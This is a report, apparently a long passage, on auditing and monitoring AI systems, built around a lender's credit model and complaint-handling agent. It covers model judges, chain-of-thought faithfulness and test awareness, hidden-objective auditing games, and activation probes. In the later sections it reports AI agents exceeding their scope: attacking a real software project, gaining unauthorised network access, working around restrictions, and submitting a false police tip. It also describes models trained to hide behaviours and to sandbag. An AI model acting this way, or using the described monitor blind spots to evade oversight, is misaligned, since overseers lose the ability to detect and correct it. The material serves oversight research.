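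This is a worst-case result, so it does not prove that attributions are misleading for the model a bank uses. The team therefore also trained neural networks on five data tables and three image collections. In almost all tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images. All the methods work for linear models, and the model's gradient (its rate of change at one point) is reliable for very small changes to the inputs.

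The theorem does not rule out the more direct approach of changing the input and querying the model again. If at least a fifth of the values in a range would noticeably change the score, 11 random trials have a 91 percent chance of finding one. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, with about 20,000 queries, sensitivity to small changes in ten inputs can be detected more than 90 percent of the time, provided the score cannot change too abruptly. That is fewer than the roughly 100,000 calls used for a single SHAP explanation in Hwang and colleagues' setting.

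Günther and colleagues extend the theory by asking whether an explanation rules out any pattern of predictions that the decision alone does not. SHAP explanations rule out no further patterns if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, but they rule out some if the depth has a known limit. A lender could therefore learn more from a panel if its vendor disclosed such a limit. However, an explanation may rule out some patterns and still not answer the applicant's question.

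### Finding errors in the data

Attributions are more useful for debugging, because a developer can check what they suggest. For example, a model might look highly accurate in tests because its training data include the number of payment reminders each borrower received. Lenders send reminders only after granting a loan, so this number is a leaked variable, meaning that it gives away the outcome and will not be available for new applicants. A panel showing that it dominates the predictions would lead the developer to the problem. Similarly, when the lender's partner website sent annual income in a monthly field, a panel would probably have shown that income contributed unusually heavily to the predictions for that site's customers.

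Günther and colleagues accept that their negative results may matter little for this kind of work. A false lead wastes some of the developer's time, and she can confirm a real one in the data. A small attribution is weaker evidence because an input's effects can cancel out. If a postcode lowers the score by 10 points when combined with the baseline income and raises it by 10 when combined with the applicant's income, its Shapley value is zero even though the model uses it.

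### Reasons for a refused applicant

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. The CFPB's commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors "actually considered or scored", and adds that more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so they may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on applying these duties to complex algorithms. Shanklin and colleagues note that the duties themselves remain.

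Attributions give lenders a systematic way to choose which reasons to report for an adverse decision. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo propose comparing the applicant with one reference profile and reporting the factors with the largest Shapley contributions. This requires much less computation than averaging over many background records. With six groups of inputs, it takes 64 model calls per reference, according to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). That paper also cautions that contributions can add up exactly even if the reference is a poor choice, and that a group such as "revolving credit" does not show whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit.

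Shanklin and colleagues show how the method can omit the most useful reason. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default (a measure of risk), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Reduction if only this factor improves | In a two-reason notice? |
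|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | No |
| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 | No |

Ranking factors by their individual effects would fix this case but fail in others. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, improving only one changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter.

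A provider can also deliberately distort explanations to make them look innocent. An applicant usually cannot check them, because she cannot query the model.

The applicant who scored 580 learns only the names of a few factors, even from an honest notice. She can check the entries behind those factors for mistakes and may get some idea of what to improve. She does not learn how much the factors would have to change to bring her to 600, whether they interact with others the notice omits, or whether one of them stands in for something else, such as where she lives. The notice also does not show that the model was right about her.

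Under a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, banks will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan and let them correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). If the credit-use figure in the example by Shanklin and colleagues were wrong, the applicant could then find the mistake even though her notice did not mention the figure.

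## Reading a language model's written reasoning and actions

A credit-scoring model returns only a number, so an analyst has to query it repeatedly to explain a score. A language-model agent leaves much more evidence. The trace of one fee complaint might contain the customer's message, six tool calls with their results and two pages of written reasoning. Most organisations don't have enough staff to read thousands of these traces a day, so they often use a second language model, called a monitor or model judge, to read them.

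*Technical primer* (December 2026), published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines monitorability as how well an observer can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to establish what it is doing and whether it works as intended. The primer cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report based partly on 25 expert interviews, examines five sources of evidence: behaviour, written reasoning, internal activity, memory and training for honesty. A company that rents a model from a vendor can usually observe its behaviour and perhaps some of its written reasoning.

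### From a trace to a flag

A model judge needs the rules the agent should have followed, the trace, a question, and a format for its answer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

For the lender's agent, the judge might receive the fee policy and the full trace, with the question "Did the agent grant a waiver that the policy does not allow?" The judge returns a score from 0 to 100, a reason and the step it refers to. The dashboard flags every trace that scores above a threshold and sends it to an employee.

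To choose the threshold, the lender needs traces that people have already checked. Suppose it has 500, of which 20 contain a forbidden waiver. At a threshold of 70, the judge flags 18 of the 20 and also 24 of the other 480. It has caught 90 percent of the violations and correctly passed 95 percent of the rest. (More than half of its flags are still false alarms, a problem that grows as violations become rarer.)

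A few lines of code can handle some checks without a judge. For example, code can compare account numbers to detect when the agent opens another customer's account, and it will give the same answer every time. A judge is more useful when the rule requires interpretation, such as deciding whether a customer's explanation counts as hardship.

A judge that reads finished traces overnight can identify waivers for the lender to reverse, but preventing a harmful action requires a check that runs before the tool call. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the AI company uses for this purpose, which screens for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, the system blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. Such checks delay every step, and false alarms interrupt legitimate work.

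### Actions are facts, reasoning is evidence

Suppose the trace shows that the agent opened account 4471 at 10:32, and its reasoning includes the sentence "I will look for a similar case to see how we handled it." If the account system wrote the log entry, we can treat it as fact that the agent opened the account. The quoted sentence is only evidence of why the agent did so. It may be accurate, or it may leave out whatever actually led to the tool call.

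Agents often finish with an account of their work, such as "I checked the policy and verified the dates." This account is a third kind of text, and it is easy to confuse with the log. It is an output like any other, and the log may show that the agent never opened the policy. A judge that receives only the account cannot check whether it is true.

Reasoning is still valuable because actions can be ambiguous. An agent that waives a fee after a customer threatens to complain to the press may have applied the hardship rule or given in to the threat, and its tool calls would be identical in both cases. Reasoning can also reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, describes checking reasoning for an intent to misbehave as a unique opportunity, but an imperfect method that misses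 some misbehaviour.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rate written reasoning on legibility, which is whether a human can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a human would need to reach the same output. For example, "The policy allows one waiver a year, she has had none, so I will grant it" has good coverage, while "checked, fine, grant it" does not. The team first confirmed that the ratings responded when it deliberately degraded the reasoning, and then found high legibility and coverage scores for several leading models on difficult benchmarks.

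A dashboard could plot both ratings daily and show when a new model version writes less usable reasoning. But high coverage shows only that the text would justify the output, so a well-written justification that played no part in the decision could get the highest ratings. Emmons and colleagues present their ratings as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

### OpenAI's test of monitorability

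In *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well a judge can work out what a model did and why. They built 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 environments. The right-hand column applies each type to the lender's agent.

| Type of test | What the researchers control | What the judge must detect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Something in the prompt that changes the model's behaviour | That it influenced the model | A note that the customer knows a manager |
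| Process | A task with only a few possible methods | Which method the model used | Refund calculated under the old or the new policy |
| Outcome-property | A task whose result can have a checkable property | Whether the result has that property | A waiver above the agent's limit |

Each test provides a known answer against which to check the judge. The researchers combined its two success rates into one measure:

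g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of cases without the property that it passes. Multiplying the two would give the lender's judge a score of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A judge that flagged everything would score 0. So would one that flagged nothing, even though it would be right about 96 percent of the lender's 500 traces. Flagging half of all cases at random would give 0.25. Swapping the two rates leaves the score unchanged, so a dashboard should also show them separately.

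Judges that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than judges that saw only its actions and outputs. Most of the models tested were fairly monitorable, but none was perfectly so. Longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor, so a company could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model would perform similarly and be easier to monitor, but it would use more computing power.

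Follow-up questions also helped. After the model had finished, the researchers asked it about its work and gave the judge the reasoning it produced in reply. The lender could reserve this for doubtful cases, for example by asking why the agent granted a waiver. However, the model writes this reply after the decision, and it can disagree with what the model does. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a case from the institute's own testing in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The model often described the attack as harmful when asked about it separately, but it still attacked in a simulated replay of the incident.

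Other researchers have adopted the measure. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) averages it within categories such as mathematics and then across categories. It also tests whether a model's answer depends causally on its written draft, to check that a high score reflects more than surface sensitivity to changes in the prompt. The test matters for a dashboard because a judge can often guess the right answer from the task, without learning from the reasoning how the model reached it.

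OpenAI's study found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale then in use. A year later, however, Taylor and colleagues reported that in UK AISI's pre-release tests of new models, many of the properties that support monitorability were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

How developers train a model can affect how informative its written reasoning is. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, discusses process supervision, in which developers train a model on the quality of its reasoning steps as well as its final answer. This may make the model safer but its reasoning less informative, and the brief leaves open which effect should take priority. A deployer cannot choose the training method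 and may not know which one the vendor used.

### How often models mention a clue that changed their answer

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to a particular answer. The six kinds of clue included a remark that a professor favoured one option and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the answer that the clue suggested, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the clue. They also corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

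Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. For both models, reasoning that left out the clue was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. This does not contradict OpenAI's result, because OpenAI compared models at different levels of reasoning effort. Anthropic compared answers at a single setting, where harder questions may produce reasoning that is both longer and less faithful.

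At these rates, an overseer learns very little when the reasoning doesn't mention a factor. Suppose a customer's postcode sways the lender's agent in 100 of 1,000 decisions, and the agent's reasoning mentions the postcode in 25 of those and in no others. The postcode then swayed 75 of the 975 decisions where the reasoning doesn't mention it, or 7.7 percent, compared with the 10 percent the lender would have estimated before reading any reasoning. A mention would be strong evidence that the postcode swayed the decision, because the reasoning mentions it only in those cases.

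These rates apply to early 2025 models and to simple clues. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with clues that were harder to use. Its article *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* reports that when a model had to work through several steps to use a clue, its reasoning nearly always showed that it had done so. A judge could also often detect the use of a clue from reasoning that did not openly acknowledge it.

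Together, the two experiments suggest that written reasoning is most reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. An agent planning a long series of transfers between accounts would probably have to write the plan down. But a model can react to a postcode, a foreign name or an angry tone without writing anything about it, and a regulator is likely to ask about these influences. To test for them, the lender would do better to change the name or postcode and rerun the case. Where the decision changes, it can check how often the reasoning mentions that input, which gives a faithfulness rate for its own agent and that input.

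### Reasoning that the deployer never receives

Most of the published results come from researchers who could read the full reasoning, which many deployers cannot do. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it did not show users the raw reasoning. ChatGPT users saw a summary written by a model instead. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI listed among its reasons competitive advantage and keeping the option of monitoring the raw text, which requires not training the model on how that text should look to users. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models likewise describes an interface that returns a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model.

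A summary adds another step at which information can be lost. If only one sentence in two pages of the agent's reasoning mentions the customer's threat to call the press, a summary may leave it out because it is so short. The lender's judge would then have no evidence that the threat influenced the agent, and the lender could not tell whether the agent or the summariser had omitted it. The lender also cannot apply OpenAI's monitorability results to a judge that reads only summaries, because those results describe a judge with access to the original reasoning.

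Without written reasoning, the judge has to rely on actions and outputs, which OpenAI found to be weaker evidence. The lender can partly make up for this in how it designs the tools. For example, the waiver tool could require the agent to name the policy clause it is applying. The lender can then check whether the clause fits the facts of the case, whether or not it was the real cause of the waiver.

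### When a detailed trace makes the judge worse

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's confident account of its own work persuades model judges to accept mistakes, and found the opposite problem.

Five models judged an assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each restaurant had to meet several criteria, such as price, food and service. The recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one. If it broke one, the judge could see a customer review that revealed the error. The instructions described the judge as an independent quality-control reviewer and warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong. The judge was asked to accept or reject the recommendation, rate its confidence, give a reason and list the evidence it used.

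The researchers varied only the presentation. Every judge assessed every recommendation in four versions: with no trace, with a four-step summary, with a check of each criterion, and with that check plus a claim that the critical criterion had been verified. This claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. In half the cases, each review had a label naming the restaurant it described. There were 4,551 usable judgments.

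The judges rejected at least 99 percent of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail, and 98 percent of these rejections named the criterion that the recommendation broke. But three of the five judges rejected correct recommendations far more often as the trace became more detailed. The table shows the share of correct recommendations that each judge rejected.

| Judge | Unlabelled reviews: no trace | Unlabelled: most elaborate trace | Labelled reviews: no trace | Labelled: most elaborate trace |
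|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent with unlabelled reviews.

Chen and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell good work from bad from its general readiness to reject:

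d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong recommendations that the judge rejects, F is the share of correct ones that it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge distinguishes wrong recommendations from correct ones better, and a lower c means it rejects more readily. For all five judges together, with unlabelled reviews, d′ rose from 2.42 without a trace to 2.66 with the detailed trace, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.59. Accuracy still dropped from 80 to 70 percent, because the judges rejected recommendations more readily.

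A lender whose judge cannot recognise violations needs a better judge, but one whose judge rejects too readily may only need to change the threshold or the evidence it supplies. In about 60 percent of the false rejections with unlabelled reviews, the stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated this reason. The remaining false rejections included some in which the judge treated a criterion as unmet because no review positively confirmed it.

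The judge's confidence did not always help identify the mistakes. Qwen's self-reported confidence averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Sending only its low-confidence decisions to a human would have missed most of the mistakes.

The researchers wrote the traces as templates instead of using logs of real work, and the evidence of each error was always visible. The study therefore does not show how judges handle errors that are hard to find, where a persuasive account might mislead them more. It still gives the lender reason to test its judge on correct cases as well as faulty ones, and to test it again whenever the format of the traces changes. The findings also support giving the judge tool results labelled with the account they belong to, and leaving out the agent's assurances that it checked everything.

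### When a model recognises a test

All these measurements depend on a model behaving in a test as it does in ordinary use. Its written reasoning sometimes provides evidence that it does not. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describes extreme scenarios involving murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In all three core scenarios, the model's reasoning contained many clear statements that it was in a test. Anthropic declined to publish full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

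A dashboard can count how often a model writes that it is being tested, but a low count is ambiguous. Anthropic expected that the model often recognised the test without writing so. Even if a judge finds no mention of testing, the model may not have treated the case as real.

A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. An overseer who reads "this is only a simulation" in such a trace learns a possible reason for the action, but can't tell from that statement whether the target was real.

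A mistaken belief about testing does not explain every such action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the tests in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked the software project. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. When UK AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

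### A false police tip, found two months late

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to press reports cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic did so on 7 October, 81 days after the submission (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

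The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's monitoring played no part in this. Submitting a form to a police website is a visible action, so recognising the problem didn't require a subtle reading of the model's reasoning, but for more than two months Anthropic had no check that detected it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four categories. The categories include submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach protected data. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal.

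The four cybersecurity incidents show how a search can miss a case that is already in the records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search overlooked another set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have had access. Anthropic discovered this set in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. A better judge would not have caught the fourth incident, because the judge never received the relevant transcripts.

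Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 percent, that contained signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed those in a second stage, which would have taken human readers about 153,000 hours at one minute per transcript. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known cases is reassuring, but four is a small number from which to estimate how many the search might miss.

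The lender would have a gap like the missing transcripts if a department connected an agent to the customer database without sending the agent's traces to the dashboard. The lender could detect the agent by comparing the database's own access records with the traces, because some recorded accesses would have no matching trace.

The police tip reached the website as soon as the model submitted it, so faster detection would not have undone it. Anthropic says its real-time classifier checks for escapes from a test environment and unexpected internet access, but this task involved live web pages from the start. After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

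## What access to the model's internals would add

The methods so far use only a model's inputs, outputs and any reasoning it writes. A vendor's engineers can also examine the model's parameters and activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. How much the lender loses without this access depends on what it wants to know.

### Two loan rules, one record

Two different procedures can make identical decisions for years and then diverge. Suppose an income rule approves everyone who earns at least €2,000 a month, and a tax rule approves everyone who pays at least €300 a month in income tax. If tax depends only on income and rises with it, and someone earning €2,000 pays €300, the two rules agree on every applicant. The lender could log a million decisions without learning which rule its vendor uses. If the government then cuts taxes so that a person earning €2,000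 pays €240, the tax rule refuses her, but the income rule still approves her.

Anyone who could read the vendor's code would see the difference at once. An analyst without the code could also find it by lowering the tax field on a test application and leaving the income unchanged. But she has to think of that test, and some rules are much harder to guess. Suppose the model also approves any application for exactly €7,313. If she resubmits a refused application with random whole-euro amounts up to €50,000, she will need about 50,000 attempts on average to discover this exception. If it also requires a particular branch and date of birth, she will almost certainly never find it.

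*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) states that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system. The usual assumption is that future cases will resemble the tested ones. If the lender runs two models on 3,000 random applications and they never disagree, it can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.1 percent of such applications. At 100,000 applications a month, up to 100 people could still get a different decision. The 0.1 percent limit also stops applying after the tax cut, because the new applications differ from the tested ones.

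### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than queries, and they distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to her own queries | Test sets, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Parameters, activations, gradients, the ability to train the model further | Stronger attacks, study of the model's mechanisms, search for dormant abilities |
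| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, the developer's own test results | Review of how the developer built and tested the model |

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. Software can follow the gradient towards an input that makes the model fail, while someone who can only query the model has to estimate the gradient from many attempts. White-box access also allows further training, which can expose abilities that a developer tried to remove, because a few harmful examples are sometimes enough to bring them back.

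Internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is difficult to get from queries. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries, she can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but with access to the activations, she can train a classifier to predict from them whether a user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to that information.

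Vendors object that access to a model's internals could leak the model. To prevent this, they could let auditors run any test on the vendor's servers without letting them copy the parameters. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, or under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues expect developers to resist unless the law requires them to cooperate. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading systems had received only black-box access and some documentation.

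### O'Neil's case for testing from outside

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) on her blog, mathbabe. She argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that finding out why is a job for the people who fix it. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones she could fix.

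O'Neil also rejects the claim that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter. She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how a system treated actual people. If the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she does not care about its underlying reasoning. She agrees that black-box explanations are often unreliable, but adds that explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense".

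O'Neil seems right about harm that has already happened. Group comparisons exposed the bias in both the health-cost model and Amsterdam's welfare model, even though Amsterdam's was open to inspection. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position that supports her on this point. It treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, because queries provide concrete evidence about the system under audit, whereas a document may describe it wrongly.

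Her argument is weaker for harm that has not happened yet. Historical data would not distinguish the income rule from the tax rule, since no past applicant lived under the new tax law. A US lender also cannot dismiss explanations as nonsense, because it has to tell a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests language models for bias by changing their activations. A steering vector is a pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as gender. Adding it to the model's activations strengthens that concept without changing the input text. This method often revealed substantial bias where ordinary input-output tests had found little. However, the researchers confirmed the bias by altering the inputs in a different way, so a better black-box test could have found it too. The result supports Casper and colleagues'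 view that an auditor without internal access can easily miss a bias, but also O'Neil's view that such an auditor can find it.

Documents are often easier to get and more useful than a model's internals, but the dispute over internals can distract from them. One sentence of documentation could have revealed the health-cost model's flaw, which was that it predicted spending instead of illness. The lender would probably learn more by asking its vendor what outcome the model predicts, and for which borrowers, than by receiving a file of parameters that it has no staff to analyse.

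### Auditing games

Researchers have tried to measure the value of different kinds of access with auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and others try to discover it. The organisers know the right answer, which they would not for an ordinary model.

In a 2025 game at Anthropic, four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, or getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This suggests that access matters, but with only four teams, the difference could be due to skill or luck. Because the three successful teams had both the parameters and the training data, the game also doesn't show how much each helped.

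In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the investigation thousands of times. They gave each language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The combinations produced 56 models.

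The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools all worked from outside:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant, raised success to 58.0 percent.
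- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message, reached 53.2 percent.
- Prefilling, in which the agent writes the first words of the model's answer, reached 51.6 percent.

These figures are for versions of the tools in which another language model wrote many varied prompts for each tool. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same tools did no better than chat, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Much of the gain therefore came from trying more prompts rather than from a new kind of access. However, a customer may not be able to copy the method, because a vendor's chat service might not offer text completion or prefilling.

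The internal tools helped the agent investigate some models and hindered it with others. Among models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool, which adjusted the activations to make the model more honest, reduced success across all the models to 22.3 percent. The adjusted models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

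The usefulness of the internal tools varied with the behaviour. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one group of runs, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded eight times with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often label, and 14 times with a model trained to describe activations in words. With two of the outside tools, it succeeded 15 times. None of the internal tools helped to find the models that flattered Anthropic researchers. User sampling found them in 15 and 14 of 16 attempts, because the models wrote messages from imaginary users who worked at Anthropic, which the agent then investigated.

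### Recovering a hidden decision rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the lender's situation. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled fields. Each model followed a randomly generated decision tree that used between one and four of the fields. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third received no training in explanation.

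An AI auditor saw 10 of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. The table shows the share it predicted correctly, give or take about two percentage points. Guessing would get roughly half right.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
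| Best internal tool (relevance patching) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing, another internal tool | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, but a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool when the explanations were truthful. When they were false or missing, relevance patching, which scores each field's influence on the output, added about four points. Most other internal tools added nothing measurable. In the last row, a simple program replaces the AI auditor. It has no internal access but knows what form the rule takes, and it came within about three points of the best internal tool in every column. A vendor would give the lender the same sort of knowledge by disclosing what type of model it uses.

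Internal access helped more with identifying the reasons for decisions. For models without explanation training, Zhong and colleagues compared the fields in the auditor's proposed rule with those in the true rule using the F1 score, which is high only if the auditor names most of the right fields and few wrong ones. Relevance patching raised the score from 61.6 to 78.4 percent. The auditor's predictions improved less because it often knew which fields mattered but not the exact thresholds. The F1 result matters more to a refused applicant who wants to know whether her postcode counted.

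The tools that failed mostly detected which fields were present in the text, not which ones affected the decision. A model can represent information without using it, so an auditor who finds a customer's postcode in the activations of the lender's agent has learned very little about whether the postcode affected the decision.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

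gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information that the tool's output provides about a new decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the earlier decisions, the model's explanation and the new case itself. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats. If the tool provides 0.02 nats, it can improve accuracy by at most ten percentage points. The tool adds no information if the auditor could already work out the decision.

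Internal tools matter less as outside evidence accumulates. When the auditor had only three decisions to learn from, relevance patching led by about ten points where explanations were false or missing, and the lead shrank as the number of decisions grew. The auditor also could not choose which cases to see. A lender that can send its vendor's model thousands of applications, changing one field at a time, would probably gain less from internal access, though it could still help the lender find a rare exception that its tests miss.

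Planted behaviours may be a poor guide to natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary significantly with how researchers trained the behaviour into the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviours nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training may leave traces that are unusually easy to find. The tests may also be too easy because a capable model could conceal its behaviour more effectively. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), neither outside testing nor internal methods reliably identified models trained to hide their abilities.

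### Monitors that read activations

Tools that read a model's internals are moving from one-off audits to continuous monitoring, partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning will miss whatever the model works out without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

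The simplest internal monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a type of behaviour from the model's activations. To train one, developers need activations from cases with and without the behaviour. They then run the probe while the model works. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time. Goodfire sells tools for analysing models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

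Natural language autoencoders do not need such examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic developed them to translate activations into text. The method uses two copies of the language model under study. One learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the other learns to reconstruct them from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. A description that omits important information makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions tend to become more informative.

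Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was treating the situation as a test, although its written reasoning did not mention this. Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested would have missed these cases. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

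Lindsey writes that concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. His team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work, but now gives priority to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). So for now, even developers with complete access to their models cannot directly read why a model made a particular decision.

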